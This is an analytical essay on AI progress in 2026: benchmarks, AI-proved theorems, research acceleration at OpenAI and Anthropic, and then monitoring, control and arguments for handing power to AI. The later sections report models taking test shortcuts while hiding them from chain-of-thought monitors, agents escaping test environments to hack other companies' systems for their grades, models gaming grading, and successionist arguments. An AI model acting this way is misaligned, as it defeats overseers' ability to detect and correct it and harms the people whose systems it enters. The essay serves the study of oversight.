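A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly full marks. Epoch AI therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model assumes that a system's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the system's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

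where a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong systems from weak ones. Epoch AI's software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. It can then compare two systems that never took the same test, as long as other systems link them.

In *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points in November. The previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a five-point lead equals about four months of progress at that rate.

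Gregory Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has shown that a rise from 130 to 140 points on this index is the same improvement as one from 160 to 170, and that every other measure of AI ability has the same weakness. The index is therefore better evidence that one model is ahead of another than that progress has doubled in speed. It is also limited by its benchmarks, which mostly test what is easy to mark.

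### Mathematics in 2026

The answer is clearer in mathematics, because nobody needs a scale to see that a machine has proved something people could not. By July 2026 the AI model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old claim about when polynomial formulas can be run backwards. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the example is very quick to verify but brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

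On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. In November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, had been open since the late 1970s. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, was also proved with AI that month.

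The blogger djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. AI did more than search for counterexamples, which made up only a fifth of its results among the top 300.

These results measure how well AI can solve problems that somebody has already stated precisely, and they leave out how often it fails. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, which means it made progress on about 9 per cent. Some of the manuscripts also contained mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

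People still choose most of the questions, and many mathematicians think choosing them matters more than answering them. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists accepted that AI can solve major problems, but argued that a solution is only a proxy for understanding. That is a good argument about what mathematics is for, but AI now often beats the best people at finding proofs, a role mathematicians expected to keep for much longer.

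### Counting agent-workdays at OpenAI

Much of AI research consists of writing code and running tests, which can be graded somewhat as mathematics can, but the choice of which experiments to run is harder to grade. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what AI contributes. In September the company announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

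OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. To get this figure, it added up how long all the agents had run and divided the total by eight hours. For every 1,000 days that people worked, agents ran for

3.1 × 1,000 × 8 = 24,800 hours.

Popular AI (2026) explains in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures running time. It doesn't show that productivity has tripled. A researcher who leaves four agents running for six hours each has used three agent-workdays, even if all four produce nothing useful. Agents also repeat each other's work, wait for experiments to finish and write code that somebody has to check.

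Even excellent agents would have trouble tripling the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, they would have to take over at least two thirds of the work, even if they finished it instantly.

OpenAI also estimated how often agents succeed. It had an AI classifier read past sessions, judge whether the agent had done what the researcher wanted, and estimate how long the task would have taken a person. OpenAI left out sessions with unclear outcomes. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person stepped in at least once. An agent that needs two corrections may still save its user most of a day, but someone has to check its work for mistakes.

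Between March and October, the share of tasks that agents finished without help rose from 23 to 46 per cent for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent for four-to-eight-hour tasks, according to figures OpenAI published in November, reported by The Rundown AI. Researchers had also changed what they delegated, so part of the gain may come from choosing more suitable tasks. Running time had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, and the median researcher was using $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, compared with about $600 in August.

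The agents' abilities remain very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models. In September, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote. Researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgment and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. But they said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for the pre-training of GPT-6.2 Astra, that model's successor. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

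Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these data to argue against forecasts based on time horizons. He estimates how long a task each company's agents can complete 80 per cent of the time in real use, and compares this with the length implied by the same models' benchmark scores. The benchmark estimate is 33 times as long as the real-use estimate for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Another of his comparisons implies that OpenAI's agents reach 80 per cent reliability only on tasks of about 12 minutes.

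The 80 per cent standard exaggerates the gap somewhat, because researchers sometimes ask for things that are impossible or badly described. If one request in five were like that, even a perfect agent could not get above 80 per cent. At 50 per cent, OpenAI's figures suggest a horizon of roughly two hours, compared with METR's 27 hours for the best public models, which is still a large gap of more than tenfold. Naam is right that METR's curve doesn't show how long a job a company can hand to an agent, although OpenAI's success rates were also rising quickly.

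### Anthropic's faster progress

The Decoder reports Anthropic's figures that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of it. Anthropic did not get eight times as much research done. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the limit as Claude wrote more code.

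Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, and commenters on LessWrong discussed how much people can infer from the eightfold figure. If coding once took half of everyone's time, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, then even instant coding could only double the amount of code people ship. An eightfold rise means at least one of these assumptions is wrong. People may be writing code that is worth less, or using code to replace other work, for example by testing ten ideas instead of thinking hard about which one to test. One commenter who builds products reported testing more ideas now, but said "we find good ones about as often as before".

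Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a more direct measure. The company estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the work from a broad request under human supervision, and longer tasks count for more. Claude also helped rate its own work. OpenAI's 46 per cent is instead the success rate on tasks that researchers had already chosen to delegate.

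Anthropic also has some evidence about judgment, from comparing the next step people took in a research session with the one a model would have chosen. The model's choice was better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026, according to gentic.news. Choosing the next step in a project was one of the skills in which researchers expected to stay ahead of AI, though it is easier than deciding which project to start.

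In March 2026, 130 research staff estimated how much AI had increased their own output, and the median answer was about fourfold. Such surveys are poor evidence. METR (2026) criticised an earlier one at Anthropic for its small sample and how it framed its questions. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them 19 per cent slower.

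The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On that guess, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the earlier rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9).

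The estimate depends on choices METR's staff made in the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. Lewis's objection also applies, because "twice as fast" assumes that points on the index are all the same size. Readers also cannot check the most important evidence, because Anthropic removed most of it from the public version, saying it could help competitors.

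Still, METR had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and its finding surprised many close followers of the subject. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic had said in the public version of its August report that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from an indicator in the private version, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

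### When self-improvement speeds up

An intelligence explosion requires more than a laboratory that works twice as fast. Good argued that machines would design better machines, but he left out how hard each improvement would be. Economists who study research account for this with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort so far doubles. Software efficiency is how much ability developers get from a given amount of compute.

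Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Two things then happen with each doubling of efficiency:

1. The next doubling is harder. Total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for every doubling, so each one takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
2. The researchers are more productive. With twice the efficiency, the same chips do twice as much research per day.

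Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 1.2, this is 2^(−0.167), or about 0.89, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it is 2^(0.429), or about 1.35, and progress slows down even though machines are doing all the work. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes a year.

| r | First doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
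| 1.2 | 12 months | 7.6 months | 4.2 months |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 39 months | 174 months |

So a fairly small difference in r determines whether the tenth doubling takes four months or more than fourteen years. Nobody knows r precisely. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated it from the history of several kinds of software and got about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 for AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

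They also assumed that r falls as software approaches its physical limits, so the acceleration eventually stops. In their simulations, there was about a 60 per cent chance that AI would fit more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. These odds depend heavily on the guess about r. The past data also come from human researchers, and smarter machines might find improvements that people would have missed.

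### Chips for experiments

The calculation assumes that research consists only of thinking, and that more thinking is always useful. But researchers, human or AI, also need chips to test their ideas, so AIs that could design a thousand experiments in an afternoon might then wait weeks to run them. *AI 2027* allowed for this limit.

Suppose doubling the thinking, with the same experiments, multiplies research effort by only 2^a, where a is less than 1. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − a) times as long as the last. If r is 1.2 and a is 0.5, each doubling takes about 1.26 times as long as the last, so progress slows. With this r, progress accelerates only if a is above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

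Better software can also reduce the compute that experiments need. If developers learn to train a given model with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments of that kind. This would remove most of the bottleneck if small experiments were enough, but often they aren't, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four laboratories to study whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of chips. Researchers seemed able to do so when the analysis counted only total compute, but extra researchers were of almost no use without extra chips once it accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The data fit both versions, so the answer depends on how many important discoveries need a frontier-sized experiment.

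OpenAI's experience in August 2026 suggests that researchers have more experiments to run than chips to run them on. The company restricted where researchers could run its Astra model because of signs that the model might be dangerously good at hacking. Over the next week, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class training experiments fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved many of them to work on other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

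*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), however, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration so far. This is evidence against the idea that a shortage of chips has already cancelled the gains from AI labour. We can infer little from it about what would happen if AI labour became a hundred times more plentiful. But companies keep buying chips, so a bottleneck that slows them down would not necessarily stop them.

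### Forecasts at the end of 2026

An estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic has changed some forecasts considerably. It was the main evidence in the *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, which Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, published on 10 November 2026. Every author now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow AI development. Before the update, even the author with the earliest forecast gave only even odds of such AI arriving before 2029.

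The two leaders of Google DeepMind are nearly as confident. Hassabis said he was "updating nearer and nearer", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026). Legg put the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

| Forecaster | What is to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
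| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65 per cent before 2028, depending on the author |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can | About 65 per cent before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI, with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |

These predictions are about different events. Legg's minimal AGI has to match a typical person, while the AI Futures Project's second forecast is about systems that beat the best experts at nearly everything. Legg and the AI Futures Project give these events roughly even odds by the same date, so the AI Futures Project expects much faster progress. Hassabis proposes a demanding test in which a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 would have to work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. No result of 2026 quite passes that test,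 because a machine that proves a conjecture still starts from a question someone else asked.

The forecasters know a lot about unreleased models, but they rely on much of the same evidence. If METR's estimate for Anthropic turned out to be closer to 1.1 than to 1.9, the AI Futures Project would have to move its dates again. Legg has been too early before, when he predicted in 2011 that human-level AI would most likely arrive in 2025. The forecasts are good reason to take 2027 or 2028 seriously as dates for AI that surpasses people at AI research. They are much weaker evidence that AI will surpass people at everything by then, because the measurements are worst for the abilities where current systems seem weakest.

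### Sutton and Vallor

Sutton gave his reasons for calling language models a dead end in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He doesn't think they will become superintelligent, and he argued roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence means learning to achieve goals in the world.
2. A language model learns to predict what a person would say, and this gives it no goal outside the text.
3. It therefore has no way to find out from experience whether what it said was right.
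4. After training, it also stops learning, whereas a squirrel learns all the time.
5. Systems that learn continually from their own experience will eventually overtake it, just as general methods have overtaken human knowledge before.

The results of 2026 count against the third step, at least as a description of current systems. A model that is rewarded when a computer accepts its proof of a theorem learns from whether it was right, and can then go beyond what people have written, as the new proofs show. Sutton might answer that this is reinforcement learning, his own subject, and therefore supports him. He would have a point, but the laboratories built these systems on language models, so language models were at least not a dead end.

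His fourth step has held up much better. An agent's weights stay fixed while it works, so after a month on a project, most of what it has learned is in its notes. It does not get better at the job the way a new employee does, which may partly explain why agents do so much worse inside companies than on benchmarks. If superintelligence requires continual learning, developers will need another invention to reach it, though they would have a great many AI researchers to help them look for it.

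Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, objects to the word "superhuman". In *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* (2024), an essay for *Noema*, she argues that a system does not exceed humanity by performing tasks faster or more accurately, because people also care for each other, feel, imagine and take responsibility for what they do. In her view, calling a machine superhuman because it gets more work done treats people as slow machines for doing work. She thinks this view of people is already dangerous, whether or not superintelligence ever arrives, because employers and governments that hold it will treat people accordingly.

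Vallor is right that the benchmarks measure only a small part of being human. A score of 174 on the Epoch index doesn't measure kindness, and nobody has shown that Claude Fable 5.2 feels anything. Calling these systems "superhuman" also makes it easy to miss how uneven they are, since a model that proves famous theorems may fail three quarters of the tasks in some kinds of programming.

But a machine can take over people's roles without surpassing people as human beings. A laboratory that wants a faster training method will use whatever finds one, and may not care whether the researcher has an inner life. Vallor's objection has more force for roles in which people value the person as well as the result, such as friend, priest or judge. People may well keep those roles after machines take over AI research, but automating AI research would do more than automating any other job to speed up the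 pressure on the roles that remain.

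## 2026: how well developers can monitor and correct their systems

As AI takes over more of AI research, people will depend more on being able to monitor and correct their systems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks this is getting harder. In *An Alien Mind*, published in September 2026, he warns that nobody is prepared for the consequences if machine intelligence keeps rising this fast. The laboratory he directs is itself trying to build more intelligent machines.

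### Grown more than designed

Pachocki writes that AI is "grown more than designed", because training produces a system too complex for anyone to describe fully. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists find circuits in a brain, but they can't use these to predict what the whole system will do in a new situation. He writes that even OpenAI's large training runs are experiments, and that the results sometimes surprise the company.

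He distinguishes goal alignment from value alignment. A goal-aligned AI tries to achieve the goal someone has given it, which includes working out what that person meant. A value-aligned AI holds general principles and acts reasonably on them even when its instructions conflict or someone is trying to trick it. If a landlord tells an agent to cut a building's heating bill, a goal-aligned agent works hard at this and doesn't fake the figures. But the cheapest method might be to leave an elderly tenant without heat in January. If the landlord never thought to forbid that, the agent needs good values to reject it.

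Pachocki admits that the boundary between goals and values is blurry, since anyone who really cares about a goal has to think about the values behind it. But customers quickly notice an agent that doesn't do what they ask, so companies have a strong commercial reason to improve goal alignment, while bad values may stay hidden until something unusual happens.

The main difficulty, in his view, is generalisation. Developers can train a model only on situations they can set up, and then customers use it in others, increasingly alongside other companies' AIs. Values that training rewarded may not carry over. Pachocki describes two common ways of teaching them, each with its own weakness:

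- An AI grader compares the model's actions with written principles and rewards those that comply. This works well on average, but it depends on which situations the grader gets to see.
- Developers build on the decent behaviour that a model has already learned about from text. If they then reward the model heavily for reaching very hard goals, it can learn motivated reasoning, in which it bends good-sounding thoughts until they permit whatever achieves the goal.

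### Three reasons the chain of thought is harder to trust

Since neither method is dependable, developers need to check what a model has learned. OpenAI's main way of checking is to read the chain of thought, which works only if the company rewards results and doesn't reward or punish the reasoning itself. If training never punishes what a model writes in its reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide anything there. Pachocki says this was the main reason OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning from users. If customers had been able to read it, the company would have faced pressure to make it presentable.

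In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk he gave while working at OpenAI, Korbak (2025) explained why models write out so much of their reasoning. A network sends each token through a fixed number of layers. A network with 100 layers can do roughly 100 steps in a row before it has to produce text, so for longer problems it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Models were also bad at keeping information out of their written reasoning, even when told to.

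Pachocki was among the researchers from rival laboratories who recommended this kind of monitoring in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), while warning that some misbehaviour would get past it. A year later he reports that OpenAI can rely on it less and less, for three reasons:

1. Models now reason while they talk to people, work with other AIs and use tools. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, so training pressure reaches text they meant to leave alone.
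2. Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it.
3. Better pre-training has made models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Some outside evidence supports the second reason. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro can control what appears in its chain of thought better than any other current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

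The third problem will probably be the hardest to fix. Developers can try to keep private reasoning separate from messages, but no company will make its models worse at thinking so that they have to write more down. Monitoring still offers some protection because a plan to deceive a laboratory for months presumably takes far more steps than a model can manage without notes, and it will stay useful for as long as that is true.

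Pachocki hopes monitors with direct access to the network's internal activity can make up for some of what is lost. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work* (2026) describes preparations for losing the chain of thought as a source of evidence. If that evidence is lost, the company expects to rely next on control measures such as barriers and other monitors.

### Google's accidental experiment

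In October 2026 Google published figures on what can happen when training penalises a model's written reasoning. They come from a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of getting a good grade without doing the task, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the details, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the finding as an example of why Google avoids penalising reasoning.

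| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Signs of shortcuts in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them | 11.2% | 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought the problem had shrunk by 61 per cent, when it had grown by about a quarter. If the signs in the solutions are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

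In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning, so the penalty was very likely the cause. The model could have avoided the penalty by giving up shortcuts, but it mostly learned not to write about them. It could have learned this without intending to deceive, because training strengthens whatever earns a better grade.

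If developers find a bad thought in a chain of thought and train the model not to write it, they may lose their best evidence that the thought is still there. They can also make this mistake without knowing, as Google did. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz says Anthropic disclosed a similar problem, which he sums up as exposing the chain of thought to grading pressure "quite a lot".

Monitoring still had some value at the end of Google's run, since the model mentioned nearly 64 per cent of its shortcuts. If it took five, and each had an independent 36.4 per cent chance of going unmentioned, the chance of missing all five would be

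0.364⁵ = 0.006,

or less than 1 per cent. A leaky monitor can therefore be very good at discovering that a model habitually cheats. It is much worse at stopping a single act that nobody can undo, and worse still if a model stays silent about one particular kind of act every time.

### When agents got out

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents left their test environments and entered other organisations' computer systems. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026), METR's president discussed OpenAI's case and patterns across the industry.

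Security specialists mostly blamed the companies for skipping basic precautions. Kapoor and Narayanan largely agree, and think known methods of control would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. It later backed away from that letter, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

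Pachocki sees a failure of alignment too. OpenAI's agents respected one boundary, which was not to manipulate people, but did other things that went against the spirit of what they had learned in other settings. This is the uneven generalisation he worries about. The two explanations are compatible, since better values would have kept the agents from trying to get out, and better barriers would have contained them even if they tried.

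The incidents are good evidence that leading laboratories' ordinary precautions did not reliably contain their agents in 2026, but much weaker evidence about takeover. The agents at Hugging Face were trying to get information about their grades, not lasting power, and the companies stopped them. Kapoor and Narayanan add that the agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, which they take as support for their view that warnings will come well before disasters. This is somewhat reassuring, although people are bound to hear most about the agents that hide badly.

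### A low risk that depends on limited ability

Anthropic regularly reports on the danger from its own models. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026, the company had raised its rating for misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

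Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports the August rating by arguing that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do serious harm unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. Anthropic is least confident about the safeguards in the worst case, where a model is misaligned in nearly everything it does and nobody knows. In that case, it thinks the safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

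METR reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less credit to alignment training or safeguards, and called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. Based on examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

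METR's review was fairly light, since it relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and METR says none of its conclusions were changed.

An invented example shows why limited ability is a temporary reason for confidence. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has dangerous hidden aims, and a 1 per cent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe before anyone stopped it. The risk is

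0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005,

or 0.05 per cent. If a later model is exactly as well aligned but has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding, the risk is 2.5 per cent, or 50 times as high. To get back to the original risk, developers would have to lower the chance of hidden aims from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and no existing test could establish a figure that small.

AI systems' abilities are also getting harder to measure, as Kinniment and colleagues reported in November. Anthropic had few tests left that its models could not pass, so for its February risk report it judged their ability to automate research mainly by asking 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic also lists the possibility that dangerous abilities might change suddenly with scale, in which case people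 could infer little about the next model from a reassuring assessment of the current one.

### Better scores on alignment tests

Newer models seem to behave better. Pachocki writes that GPT-6 Astra is "significantly better aligned" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and credits methods OpenAI had long been working on. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases it tried to game its grading during training. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote that most models of the time were already "pretty well aligned", and that he would probably choose the considered values of Claude 3 Opus over those of an average person.

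Hubinger was still very worried about future models, but success with present ones could be more useful than his worry suggests. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Joe Carlsmith argues that strange motives matter most in a system that pursues long-term goals extremely hard. Developers don't have to build systems like that. An AI of intermediate ability could have motives quite unlike a person's and still do useful safety research, if it reliably refused to take certain actions.

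Good scores may only mean that a model has learned to do well on the tests, as Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. In March 2026, METR raised a related doubt that Anthropic's models might recognise tests and behave well only during them. Better scores are probably some evidence of better alignment, because it would be strange if years of alignment work had improved only test-taking. But they can't support the 0.1 per cent figure in the example above.

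### Who presses the switches

An essay on the Chinese business site Huxiu (2026), published three days after Pachocki's, rejects his description of AI as something grown. It argues that a gardener isn't fully responsible for a plant because nature supplies the seed and the weather. In AI, people write the objective, filter the data, approve the computing budget and decide when training stops and when the model goes on sale. The essay accepts that they don't understand what forms inside the network, but argues that this doesn't make it uncontrollable. It adds that people don't conclude the market economy has escaped human control just because they can't predict the full course of a financial crisis.

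This is a good argument about responsibility. If a company's agent breaks into somebody's computers, the company shouldn't be able to blame nature, because it chose to build, train and run the agent. Kapoor and Narayanan also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do.

It is a weaker argument about control, because people can choose everything that goes into training and still not get the behaviour they want. People added the penalty in Google's small run, though they had not meant to apply it to the reasoning, and the model learned to take shortcuts without revealing them. Financial crises are also a poor example for the essay. Before 2008, governments had the legal power to restrain their banks, but most governments understood the danger too late to use that power well.

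An off switch has the same limitation, as Wiener pointed out in 1960. According to Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, OpenAI's agents began getting out in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI could have switched them off at any time in those two months.

Pachocki's plan is also circular, according to the essay. He wants automated researchers to help solve alignment, so people would be using a system they don't understand to learn how to understand it. This doesn't necessarily rule out the plan, since mathematicians can accept a proof from a model they don't understand when a simple program can check each line. But nobody has a similar checker for the claim that a model is safe, so the plan depends on finding alignment work that is easier for people to check than to do.

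The proposed alternative is to open the laboratories, an idea illustrated by an old Chinese story. A craftsman shows a king a singing puppet so lifelike that it winks at the royal concubines. When the furious king threatens to kill him, the craftsman takes the puppet apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. Anyone can already inspect the inside of an open-weight model, but they find billions of numbers that they can't interpret either. Openness would help more with testing, since outsiders could repeat a company's experiments instead of trusting its summary.

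Developers do still intervene. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training after the incidents. But slowing down sets a company back more as its AI takes on more of its research, especially if its rivals keep going.

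## 2023 to 2026: whether people should hand over control

Most researchers who monitor AI systems and build ways to switch them off want people to stay in charge. Some people in and around the AI labs think humanity should one day give up control, or will have no better choice. In the autumn of 2026, they and their critics argued about this in public, often using the same word for several different hopes.

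### Replacement, handover and merging

Successionists want AI to replace humanity. Torres quotes Sigal Samuel of Vox, who defines them as people who believe that AIs could become our moral superiors, and that it is therefore wrong even to align them with human values. They accept that people might die out as a result. Teslo discusses *The Silicon Man*, an essay by Ginevra Lily Davis, who calls people a "bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed.

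Handoverists want people to survive and live well, and think an aligned AI might run human affairs better than people can. The essayist Scott Alexander distinguished them from successionists in *Against Against Handover*, published in October 2026. According to Michael Parekh's *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026), Alexander finds handover plausible and thinks almost everyone in AI safety opposes successionism.

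Other people hope to become machines, as Minsky did, by adding artificial parts to their brains or copying their minds into computers.

| | Who makes the final decisions | What happens to biological people |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | AI, whether or not it cares about people | They may die out |
| Handover | AI that is meant to serve people's interests | They survive in its care |
| Merging | People who have become partly or wholly machines | Supporters disagree |

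Elon Musk has made remarks that fit all three. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that Musk expects people to be "like pet Labradors" to a superintelligence and has backed technology to connect brains to computers. Teslo quotes him describing the spread of superintelligence to the stars as a great success for a "biological bootloader". It is often hard to tell whether someone who talks like this wants the outcome or only expects it, and much of the later quarrel was about that question.

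### Sutton's four steps

Rich Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, has spoken in favour of succession since 2023. In the 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Richard Sutton*, he gave the argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation dominates the world, and there is "no consensus about how the world should be run".
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
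3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will inevitably gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession to AI, or to people whom AI has augmented, is "sort of inevitable".

Countries can stop one technology without agreeing on how to run everything else, even though nobody runs the world. Countries that agree on very little have all refused to allow human cloning or at least not pursued it. Sutton's conclusion holds only if every attempt to hold back superintelligence eventually fails, and present disagreement cannot establish that. Still, the longer a ban has to last, the more likely he is to be right, because a single failure would be enough.

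Researchers may be able to build superintelligence without figuring out how intelligence works, since developers have already built systems that prove famous theorems without understanding what happens inside them. Nothing in the results of 2026 suggests that AI cannot surpass human ability. But whether people stop at human level is partly their choice, so this step of the argument depends on the claim that they cannot agree to stop.

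Sutton's conclusion depends most on the last step of his argument, from intelligence to power, which he doesn't defend separately in the interview. Among people, intelligence and power are only loosely linked. Some of the cleverest physicists alive built the atomic bomb, but politicians decided when to use it. A much larger gap in intelligence might give the more intelligent side power, as it gave humans power over gorillas. Yet an AI could manage enormous resources and still take orders, if its goal were to do what people asked. Sutton's argument makes it likely that machines will become the most capable thinkers and do most of the work, but he needs a further premise about their goals to show that they will also make the final decisions.

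His conclusion is also very broad. A world where our great-grandchildren have brain implants and still hold elections would count as succession to augmented humans, and many people who dread succession would be relieved to get it. He gives no date, so someone could accept all four steps and still hope to delay succession for three hundred years.

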